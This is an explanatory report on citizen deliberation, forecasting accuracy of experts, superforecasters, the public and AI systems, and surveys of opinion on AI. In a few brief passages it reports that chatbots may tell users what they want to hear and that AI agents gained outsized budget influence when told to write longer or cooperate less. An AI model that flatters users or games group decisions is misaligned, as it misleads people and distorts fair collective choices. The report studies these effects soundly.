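When like-minded people discuss politics, they often end up more extreme than they began, which psychologists call group polarisation. One explanation is that people mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favoured, and another is that they want to look like good members of the group. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, put 63 people in Colorado into groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers.

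Deliberative polls have tended instead to bring opinions closer together. In the data Hewitt and colleagues used, the spread of opinion fell slightly, by about 0.13 points on the 10-point scale, and the gap between the parties narrowed. Deliberative polls mix people with different views and give them arguments from both sides, whereas each Colorado group was made up of like-minded people by design. Group polarisation is therefore a serious danger for discussions among friends or party members, but it is probably not a good reason to reject a well-mixed panel.

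Confident speakers can dominate even a mixed group. Stanford's platform limits this without a human moderator. People join a visible queue and get 45 seconds each, interruptions last at most 15 seconds, and anyone who has been silent for about three minutes receives a private prompt to speak. Software flags possible abuse, but a human supervisor decides what to do about it. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by ordinary video call with a moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. So the software seems to be an adequate substitute for a moderator, although confident people may have had too much influence in every version, since equal speaking time does not guarantee equal influence.

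The choice of questions is harder to make neutral. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), the 2024 forum asked how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users", which assumes that they should. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the 2025 forum's guiding questions as how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. These questions are useful to a company designing a product, but a government might want to ask whether some systems are too dangerous to build, and answers about product settings are little help with that. Outside experts vetted the briefings, but checking a briefing for balance doesn't add a question that the organisers left out. Participants may notice some of this, since 20 per cent of those at the glasses forum agreed that the platform sometimes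 tried to influence their group's opinions.

The evidence is weakest against the objection that participants selected themselves. Only about one in ten of the Americans YouGov interviewed in 2023 went on to deliberate. The researchers weighted the results to match the population's age, sex, race and education, but this does not correct for participants being unusually fond of discussion. The control group helps, since its members had also expressed interest. But 59 per cent of invited Americans dropped out, compared with 39 per cent of the control group, so the people left in each group may have differed. In Germany, participants and the control group differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event began.

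Automated moderation may make self-selection worse. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,850 people read about deliberation tasks that either a human or an AI would run. People were less willing to take part when AI was in charge, an effect the paper calls an "AI penalty". If people who distrust AI stay away from discussions it runs, an AI-run poll on how to regulate AI will lose some of the participants whose views are most needed.

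### AI as a mediator and a representative

AI can also help a group write down what it agrees on. In 2024, researchers led by Google DeepMind, an AI company, published tests of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of statements the group might share, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members write criticisms, the system produces new drafts, and the members vote.

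Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The simulated election contributed most to the system's success. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share of the group. The system may be a good way to look for compromise, but it favours statements that people like, whether or not they are true. A group that shares a mistake about reactor safety would probably endorse a statement that repeats it.

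In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on policies such as facial recognition with an AI guide before joining a group discussion. Their opinions moved by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale during this stage, compared with 0.24 in the control group. During the discussion itself, they moved by 0.55 points, compared with 0.70 in the control group. The AI guide brought some of the change forward without altering its overall direction. This could be useful if it means people form their own views before hearing everyone else's, since the Zurich students' answers became much less diverse when they saw each other's.

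Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied how people respond to decisions they disagree with. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of work, and a display let others hear short recordings from people with different views on policies such as the minimum wage. All 181 participants then saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had used the display found the process more legitimate and understood other people's views better, though they were not consistently more willing to talk to them. A government might find this valuable for getting the public to accept a difficult decision about a technology, even if the decision is a bad one.

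AI agents could also take part in a discussion in a citizen's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people try three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred to take part themselves, and agents came second. Agents closed 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct participation.

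However, in almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence over the final budget when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Their influence also depended on the underlying model. Even if software lets everyone send a representative, people who know how to instruct one, or can afford a better one, could still get more than their share.

### Using deliberative polls to judge chatbots

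Many people now discuss politics with chatbots, and it's hard to tell when a chatbot's influence is good for them. Hewitt and colleagues suggest comparing it with the influence of a deliberative poll. If conversations with a chatbot move people in the same direction as balanced briefings and discussion do, that is some reason to think the influence is healthy.

In one experiment, researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and recruited 4,088 people to talk to one of six chatbots. Three quarters discussed a set of the proposals for about ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed them with a chatbot, and there was no such pattern among people who talked about travel. The six chatbots, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had very similar effects.

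However, the partisan gap, which had narrowed in the polls, was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this.

The polls are also a rough benchmark. More than half of the proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum, where very few American opinions moved clearly further than the control group's. Many of the measured shifts on those proposals are therefore probably noise. That noise makes a pattern across the whole set harder to detect, so finding one is fairly impressive, but a comparison on any single proposal means very little. Even a precise match would show only that a chatbot resembles a deliberative poll, which could itself have moved people in the wrong direction. Hewitt and colleagues accept this and advise developers not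 to train chatbots to match the polls.

### What simulated citizens cannot supply

Having language models play the citizens would be cheaper still. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) first checked whether models could reproduce ordinary Korean opinion. They gave a model 640 detailed profiles of imaginary Koreans and compared its answers with national surveys. The simulated shares were wrong by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. When one group of real people favoured a policy more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right in only 49 of 110 cases, no better than chance. The simulated people were also too alike. Two of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical pairs of answers nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for real people.

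Jang and colleagues then tried to recreate a 2017 deliberation in which South Korean citizens considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 simulated participants from the records of people who had answered the first survey. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 per cent at the start, 59.3 per cent after they had studied the issue, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day discussion. In the simulations, initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model. After the simulated discussion, all six models produced a majority for stopping construction, whereas the real panel recommended finishing it.

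In the simulated debates, participants gave reasons, replied to each other and often changed sides. But when the researchers hid everyone else's contributions, the simulated participants still reached similar positions, so most of the changes were not responses to other people's arguments. The test was also an imperfect match for the real event, which offered much more, including expert presentations, questions and moderators.

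A simulation therefore can't yet reliably show what a population thinks or how discussion would change its views. Better models might improve the predictions, but they still couldn't replace participants. A real participant may know something about living beside a reactor that nobody has written down. She also learns from the event and can explain it to her neighbours, and she can refuse to accept a risk on her own behalf, which no model can do for her. Jang and colleagues suggest a more modest use of simulated debates, to bring out arguments on both sides, though they couldn't test whether these cover what real people would raise. An organiser could still use one to look for gaps in a briefing booklet before the participants arrive.

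## Forecasts by the public, trained forecasters and experts compared with outcomes

Forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known, unlike most questions in deliberative polls, which record how opinions change. For the predictive part of a decision, and for outcomes known within a few years, scoring forecasts is the most direct test of whether lay judgement matches expert judgement.

### Three earlier comparisons

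Much of the modern doubt about expert forecasts comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who made a living by advising or commenting on politics and economics. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. The experts would have scored better by giving every possible answer the same probability. They did little better inside their specialism than outside it, and they were less accurate than simple rules that extended past trends.

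The study's closest equivalent to a lay group, Berkeley undergraduates who had read a short briefing, did clearly worse than the experts. General knowledge of world affairs apparently helped, while further specialisation added little.

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), a project led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, teams of social scientists used past data to predict the next twelve months of trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Because the study compared a crowd with separate teams, it doesn't show that a typical citizen matched a typical scientist. Scientists who had studied the particular trend, or who used simpler models, did better than their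 colleagues.

Both of those studies scored accuracy, whereas Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested agreement with experts. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged as worth checking, while more than a thousand laypeople rated the same articles from the headline and opening sentence. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group of laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. This result is useful to a company deciding which posts to check first. But the fact-checkers often disagreed, so the standard was not very high. The articles were also about things that had already happened, and spotting a doubtful headline is a different skill from predicting what a new technology will do.

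### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence on forecasts about dangerous technologies comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or climate. They answered 172 questions about future events, some looking two years ahead and others as far as 2100. They also explained their reasoning to each other and could earn money by persuading others.

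The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best group of tournament participants from the worst, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

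That figure probably describes individual members of the public. The institute reports it under a heading about individual forecasters and discusses combined forecasts separately, without giving an accuracy figure for the public's. The distinction matters because the case for lay judgement rests on the accuracy of crowds, not individuals. Among the tournament's participants, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If the public had gained the same amount, its median would still have been 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical participant. It might have gained more, since people who know less tend to give more widely scattered forecasts, but only if their errors differed from one another.

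*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that skilled forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts. The tournament supports the first claim but not the third. On the second, individual participants did not beat either of two simple models, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did not beat the trend model either, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change model.

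The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule can score well for years and then miss the event that a government most needed warning of. Still, a citizen who simply extended the recent trend would have been hard to beat on these questions, which suggests that briefings for citizens' assemblies should include the recent trend for anything members are asked to predict.

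### Where the forecasters went wrong

Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
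| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, where lower is better. Both groups did worse than always saying 50 per cent, which would have scored 0.25. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, so knowing the field helped.

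These four questions provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would have missed all four. Averaging the forecasts could not have corrected the error, because most participants erred in the same direction.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had again expected more progress than superforecasters, which this time made them less accurate. Specialists may simply be more hopeful about technology in general, which happened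 to make them more accurate about AI, but two fields are too few to tell.

### Whom to believe about 2100

The disagreements that matter most for governing technology are about outcomes that aren't yet known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even after months of debate with money at stake.

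The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of each long-term risk. So far, then, their record over the past few years offers almost no help in choosing between long-term risk estimates of 1 per cent and 6 per cent. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on each person's score, which would hide a modest relationship.

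Differences in who joined and who stayed make the comparison harder to interpret. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement worry about extinction. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried, even for their fields.

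The public's estimates of such risks are even harder to use. When the institute asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", their answers came out about a million times lower than when it asked for a percentage. That is like the difference between 5 per cent and 1 in 20 million. The odds version seems to have come with examples of very rare events, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, people who can be moved that far by a response format do not have a stable probability in mind. A referendum campaign could produce whichever number it wanted by choosing the format. (Nobody has run the same check on the experts.)

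More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One concerns whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Experts put the probability at 9 per cent and superforecasters at 1 per cent.

### LEAP and the speed of AI

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey that allows it to compare the same groups much more often. The panel has roughly 340 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They forecast AI's progress and effects every month or so. The institute weights the public's answers to match the American population, but most of the public participants were especially engaged in earlier research, so they probably forecast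 better than average.

In the first three surveys, the public's median forecast was for less progress than the experts' on 71 per cent of questions and for more on 21 per cent. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the public expected 12 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. Experts also disagreed among themselves about how likely AI was to help substantially in solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The most confident quarter put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and the least confident quarter put it at 30 per cent or less.

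By spring 2026 the experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations, while the public had hardly moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports these median or average forecasts:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
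| The same question nine months earlier | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Longest software task AI can do by the end of 2026, in hours of expert work | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

For the last two questions, AI must succeed 80 per cent of the time on tests run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was above the public's forecast for December.

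The three groups made similar forecasts for 2026, but their forecasts of when AI would complete eight-hour tasks were up to nine years apart. One possible reason is that many people extend a trend by adding the same amount each year, whereas AI's performance on this test had been growing exponentially. If the length of tasks AI can complete rises from 1.5 to 3 hours in a year, reaching eight hours would take more than three further years by adding 1.5 hours a year, but less than a year and a half by doubling every year. Learning this alone would give a citizen a better chance of forecasting AI, and a teacher could explain it in about ten minutes.

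### A question that asked something else

The institute first reported that the average expert in LEAP saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a result that has been widely quoted. A blogger who writes as titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

These questions have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. She expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. She should then forecast that 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 per cent, of the panel will choose "rapid". Someone who thought the panel would answer at random could give the same figure while holding different beliefs about AI. At least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question,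 and members of the public, who had to read three and a half pages of scenarios, are unlikely to have understood it better.

The institute corrected its wording. It defended asking about a vote in 2030 because the result will be a fact, while nobody can score an opinion about whether progress was rapid. Wanting a question that can be scored is reasonable, but the resulting number measures neither belief about AI nor belief about the panel. Asking both questions separately, as titotal suggests, would have solved the problem. Another critic objected that even the "slow" scenario included robots that load dishwashers in some homes, which left no suitable option for people who expected less. The dispute concerned one of 18 questions and does not affect the panel's other findings.

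### Todd's scoring

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. The error was large on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd, a writer on AI who expected faster progress than most of the panel, predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In LEAP's early surveys, only 23 per cent of experts and 6 per cent of the public had expected AI to master this test by 2030.

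AI advanced in mathematics faster than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

Todd's method somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. If a forecast is about what AI will achieve by December 2026, it can be proved too low in October but can't be proved too high until the deadline, so scoring forecasts early finds more underestimates than overestimates. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss. Neither problem could explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, and several of the forecasts he checked were for dates that had already passed, so early scoring did not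 affect them. Forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

People who follow AI closely can predict test scores quite well. In a survey that the research group Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people, mostly early in AI careers and very worried about AI's risks, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. But they expected the leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also thought 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. This fits the idea that specialists' advantage shrinks when they predict how customers and voters will behave. The survey had no lay group, so we can't tell whether ordinary people would have predicted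 their own concerns better.

### Forty-nine citizens against eight superforecasters

The public's best chance is to answer as a crowd on questions not specifically about AI, and none of these comparisons tested that. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a test designed mainly for AI systems, came closer. For the first round, in July 2024, the researchers recruited 500 members of the public online and 39 superforecasters. Each person answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. Some questions came from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generated the rest from public data, such as whether protests in Niger would rise by 10 per cent. Each question received about 49 answers from the public and about eight from superforecasters, and the researchers scored each group's median.

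The public's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.121, compared with 0.096 for the superforecasters' median. A well-calibrated forecaster who was equally confident on every question would get those scores by being right 86 per cent and 89 per cent of the time, respectively. The public's median was more accurate than the superforecasters' on 22 per cent of the questions. Overall, the crowd of citizens was less accurate, but it trailed the superforecasters by much less than the individuals in the 2022 tournament appear to have done.

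We can't tell how much of the gap between the public and the superforecasters was due to skill. The public had an hour for 20 questions, or three minutes each, including time to write a reason. The superforecasters had nine days, and from about halfway through they could read and discuss each other's forecasts. More time might have helped the public a lot, and a citizens' assembly would provide it. Adding people probably would not have helped much, because each question already had 49 answers, and most of the error left after combining that many is shared across the group.

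The scores also overstate both groups' skill. On market questions, forecasters could see the current market price and could score well by copying it. Because many questions were still open, the researchers compared some forecasts with later market prices instead of final outcomes.

### AI systems catch up

In that first round, the best language model scored 0.122, about level with the public's median. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, the public's median fell from second place on ForecastBench, behind only the superforecasters, to 22nd by October 2025.

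In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

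"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". When the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a difference as large as the one observed would often arise by chance if they were. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. A wide range of true differences would fit these results. The systems had also answered different questions from the superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* adjusts for this by penalising mistakes less on hard questions and giving less credit on easy ones.

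Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared the latest AI with people who made their forecasts in 2024, working "largely alone" and with little chance to update. It adds that many of the questions were trivial, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, and that AI systems might just be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

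Karger and colleagues describe a group stage, so the complaint about working alone is overstated, although a few days of discussion are much less than a season in a team. The complaint about old forecasts is fair, and the institute had listed it among its own caveats. Metaculus now runs a test that avoids this problem by having its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In mid-2025 the professionals led the best AI systems by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 ten professionals led a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

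Copying market prices is a more serious problem, and it affects the human scores too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market prices their forecasters had been shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. The two leaders may therefore be equally good partly because both started from the same good estimate and improved it slightly. Questions about a new technology usually have no market, so neither would have that starting point.

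The best AI systems now appear to forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within months. Nobody has shown that these systems forecast better than skilled people, or that either group can forecast accurately decades ahead.

### Citizens who consult an AI

In principle, a voter can get a forecast close to a superforecaster's without any training. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which help from a language model made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. That is more than the roughly 10 per cent gain from an hour of probability training.

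The chatbot on a voter's phone may be much less accurate than the top-ranked systems, though. Dominus reports that ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on market questions when they were not given the market price, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and higher is better. With the price they scored 68.1, less than the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it. These models had no news search and some were old, so a current chatbot that can search the web should do better. But a citizen has no easy way to tell a well-researched forecast from a fluent guess. Asking more chatbots does not help if most of them forecast poorly. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, although the ten best had nearly matched them.

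Widespread use of AI forecasts would also make voters' errors more alike. Suppose citizens judging alone are right 55 per cent of the time, and a popular AI system is right 80 per cent of the time. If everyone follows it, each citizen will be right 80 per cent of the time, and so will the majority. Condorcet's ideal electorate of independent voters would become less accurate, because its majority is almost never wrong. A real electorate could still become more accurate, because its members already share news sources and mistakes. The electorate would do best if people treated the AI's forecast as one opinion among several. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI system was slightly less accurate than a busy prediction market, but that combining the two beat the market alone because they made different mistakes.

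Voters also need more than accurate forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that a probability alone is of little use to someone making a decision, who needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less so. AI could help by quickly working through many alternatives, which would be too slow and expensive for a panel of people. For example, a citizen could ask how likely a serious accident would be if the government licensed a technology, banned it, or waited five years.

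The expected-value formula requires a set of these probabilities for each policy, but scoring can check only some of them. If the government grants the licence, nobody will observe what would have happened under the ban. An AI system could therefore be badly wrong about every policy that governments tend to reject and still have an excellent record. Researchers could reduce this problem by scoring forecasts on technologies that some countries or towns adopted and others rejected, such as nuclear power and modified crops. But if a technology spreads across borders, there may be no separate cases to compare.

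Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes a related point about deciding what to ask, which comes before any forecast. In every study here, researchers or betting sites chose the questions. A forecaster who is asked only about test scores and company revenue is not penalised for failing to mention a harm that the questions left out. Citizens might notice some of those harms, but Brier scores don't measure whether they do.

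## Surveys of what the public knows and wants, and how it differs from experts

Researchers mostly use surveys to find out what people want, which forecast scores don't measure. Surveys are cheap and can reach a cross-section of the population. Unlike a deliberative poll, an ordinary survey records the opinions people hold at the time they are asked.

### The same questions for the public and for specialists

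The most useful comparison on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024, from a panel it recruits by drawing home addresses at random. From August to the end of October, 1,013 AI experts answered many of the same questions. These experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population, but it couldn't do the same for the experts because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the expert population. The expert results therefore represent only the people who replied.

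| View | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Very worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
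| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public. But when Pew asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much, 56 per cent of experts chose too little, as did about six in ten of the public.

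The public expected AI to destroy more jobs overall than the experts did, but was only about half as likely as the experts to expect losses among truck drivers. Perhaps the experts had followed driverless vehicles more closely. This is a disagreement about facts, so it will become clear over time who was right.

Some of the gap arises because most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of women. Since the overall figure was 56 per cent, about three quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 per cent, so the sex ratio explains six or seven points of the 39-point gap.

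Experts' views also differed by employer. Of those at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. People in industry may know the companies better, may be defending their employer, or may have taken the job because they already trusted the industry.

Since then the public has become more pessimistic about jobs. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71 per cent now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 about two thirds of adults thought AI was advancing too fast and 2 per cent thought too slowly. Pew did not ask experts these newer questions, so we can't tell whether the gap between experts and the public has grown.

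### A more hopeful sample of the public

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of LEAP, its forecasting panel, how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 42.0 per cent expected a positive effect, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters.

The figure for LEAP's experts is almost the same as for Pew's, but the figure for its public is 25 points higher than for Pew's. The two samples of the public differ more from each other than LEAP's public differs from LEAP's experts. One likely reason is that LEAP's public sample is unusually engaged. Another is that Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", and only about half of the public took a side, with 17 per cent positive and 35 per cent negative. Even among those who took a side, only a third were positive, so the extra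 options probably don't explain the whole difference.

However, two thirds of LEAP's public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with about half in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Among LEAP's experts, 68.4 per cent expected the same, as did 50.9 per cent of superforecasters. The groups differed more on problem-solving, which 72.7 per cent of experts and 48.6 per cent of the public expected AI to improve.

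In LEAP's forecasts, members of the public expected AI to matter less by 2040 than the experts did, which suggests that the public's greater pessimism does not come from imagining more powerful machines.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

People who expect the same future can still want different laws. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The groups made similar forecasts. Every group's median forecast for economic growth to 2030 was 2.4 or 2.5 per cent a year. On average, economists put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 14 per cent, and the public put it at 18 per cent.

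Participants also read descriptions of six policies, including their funding, and said whether the government should adopt each one "with at most minor alterations". The table shows the share who said yes.

| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers in industries at risk | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
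| Large federal programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job for any adult who wants one | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Both the public and economists favoured retraining. They differed most over guaranteed jobs paying at least $15 an hour, funded by a 0.5 per cent value-added tax. About 57 per cent of the public supported the idea, while about the same share of economists opposed it.

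Differences in forecasts seem to explain little of the gap in support between economists and the public, at least for the two outcomes participants had to predict, which were economic growth and the share of adults working or looking for work. The median economist thought guaranteed jobs would raise that share by 1 percentage point by 2030 and leave growth unchanged. The public's median forecasts were 2 points for the share and 0.1 points for growth. For the electricity tax, both groups' median forecasts were zero on both outcomes, yet their support for it differed by 25 points.

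However, economists also made predictions that nobody asked them to quantify. Some wrote that guaranteed jobs would draw workers away from more productive ones, or that the tax would push data centres abroad. Medians also hide variation. Karger and colleagues found that people disagreed more within groups than between them, so it would be worth checking whether the individuals who expected most from a policy were also those who supported it.

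Self-interest probably explains some of the difference. A guaranteed job with health insurance is worth more to someone who might be laid off than to a professor. Only 35 per cent of the economists were from North America, so many of them would neither take such a job nor pay the tax, though the researchers adjusted for this by giving North Americans more weight. But self-interest can't explain everything, because the AI specialists, about half of whom worked in the industry, supported taxing AI more than the economists did.

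Different values, such as views on whether the state owes everyone a job, plausibly explain much of the remaining gap, but the paper does not measure how much. The groups may also have put in different amounts of effort, since economists earned $100 an hour for at least five hours, while members of the public got $30 or $40 for the whole survey.

### What European specialists think of citizen participation

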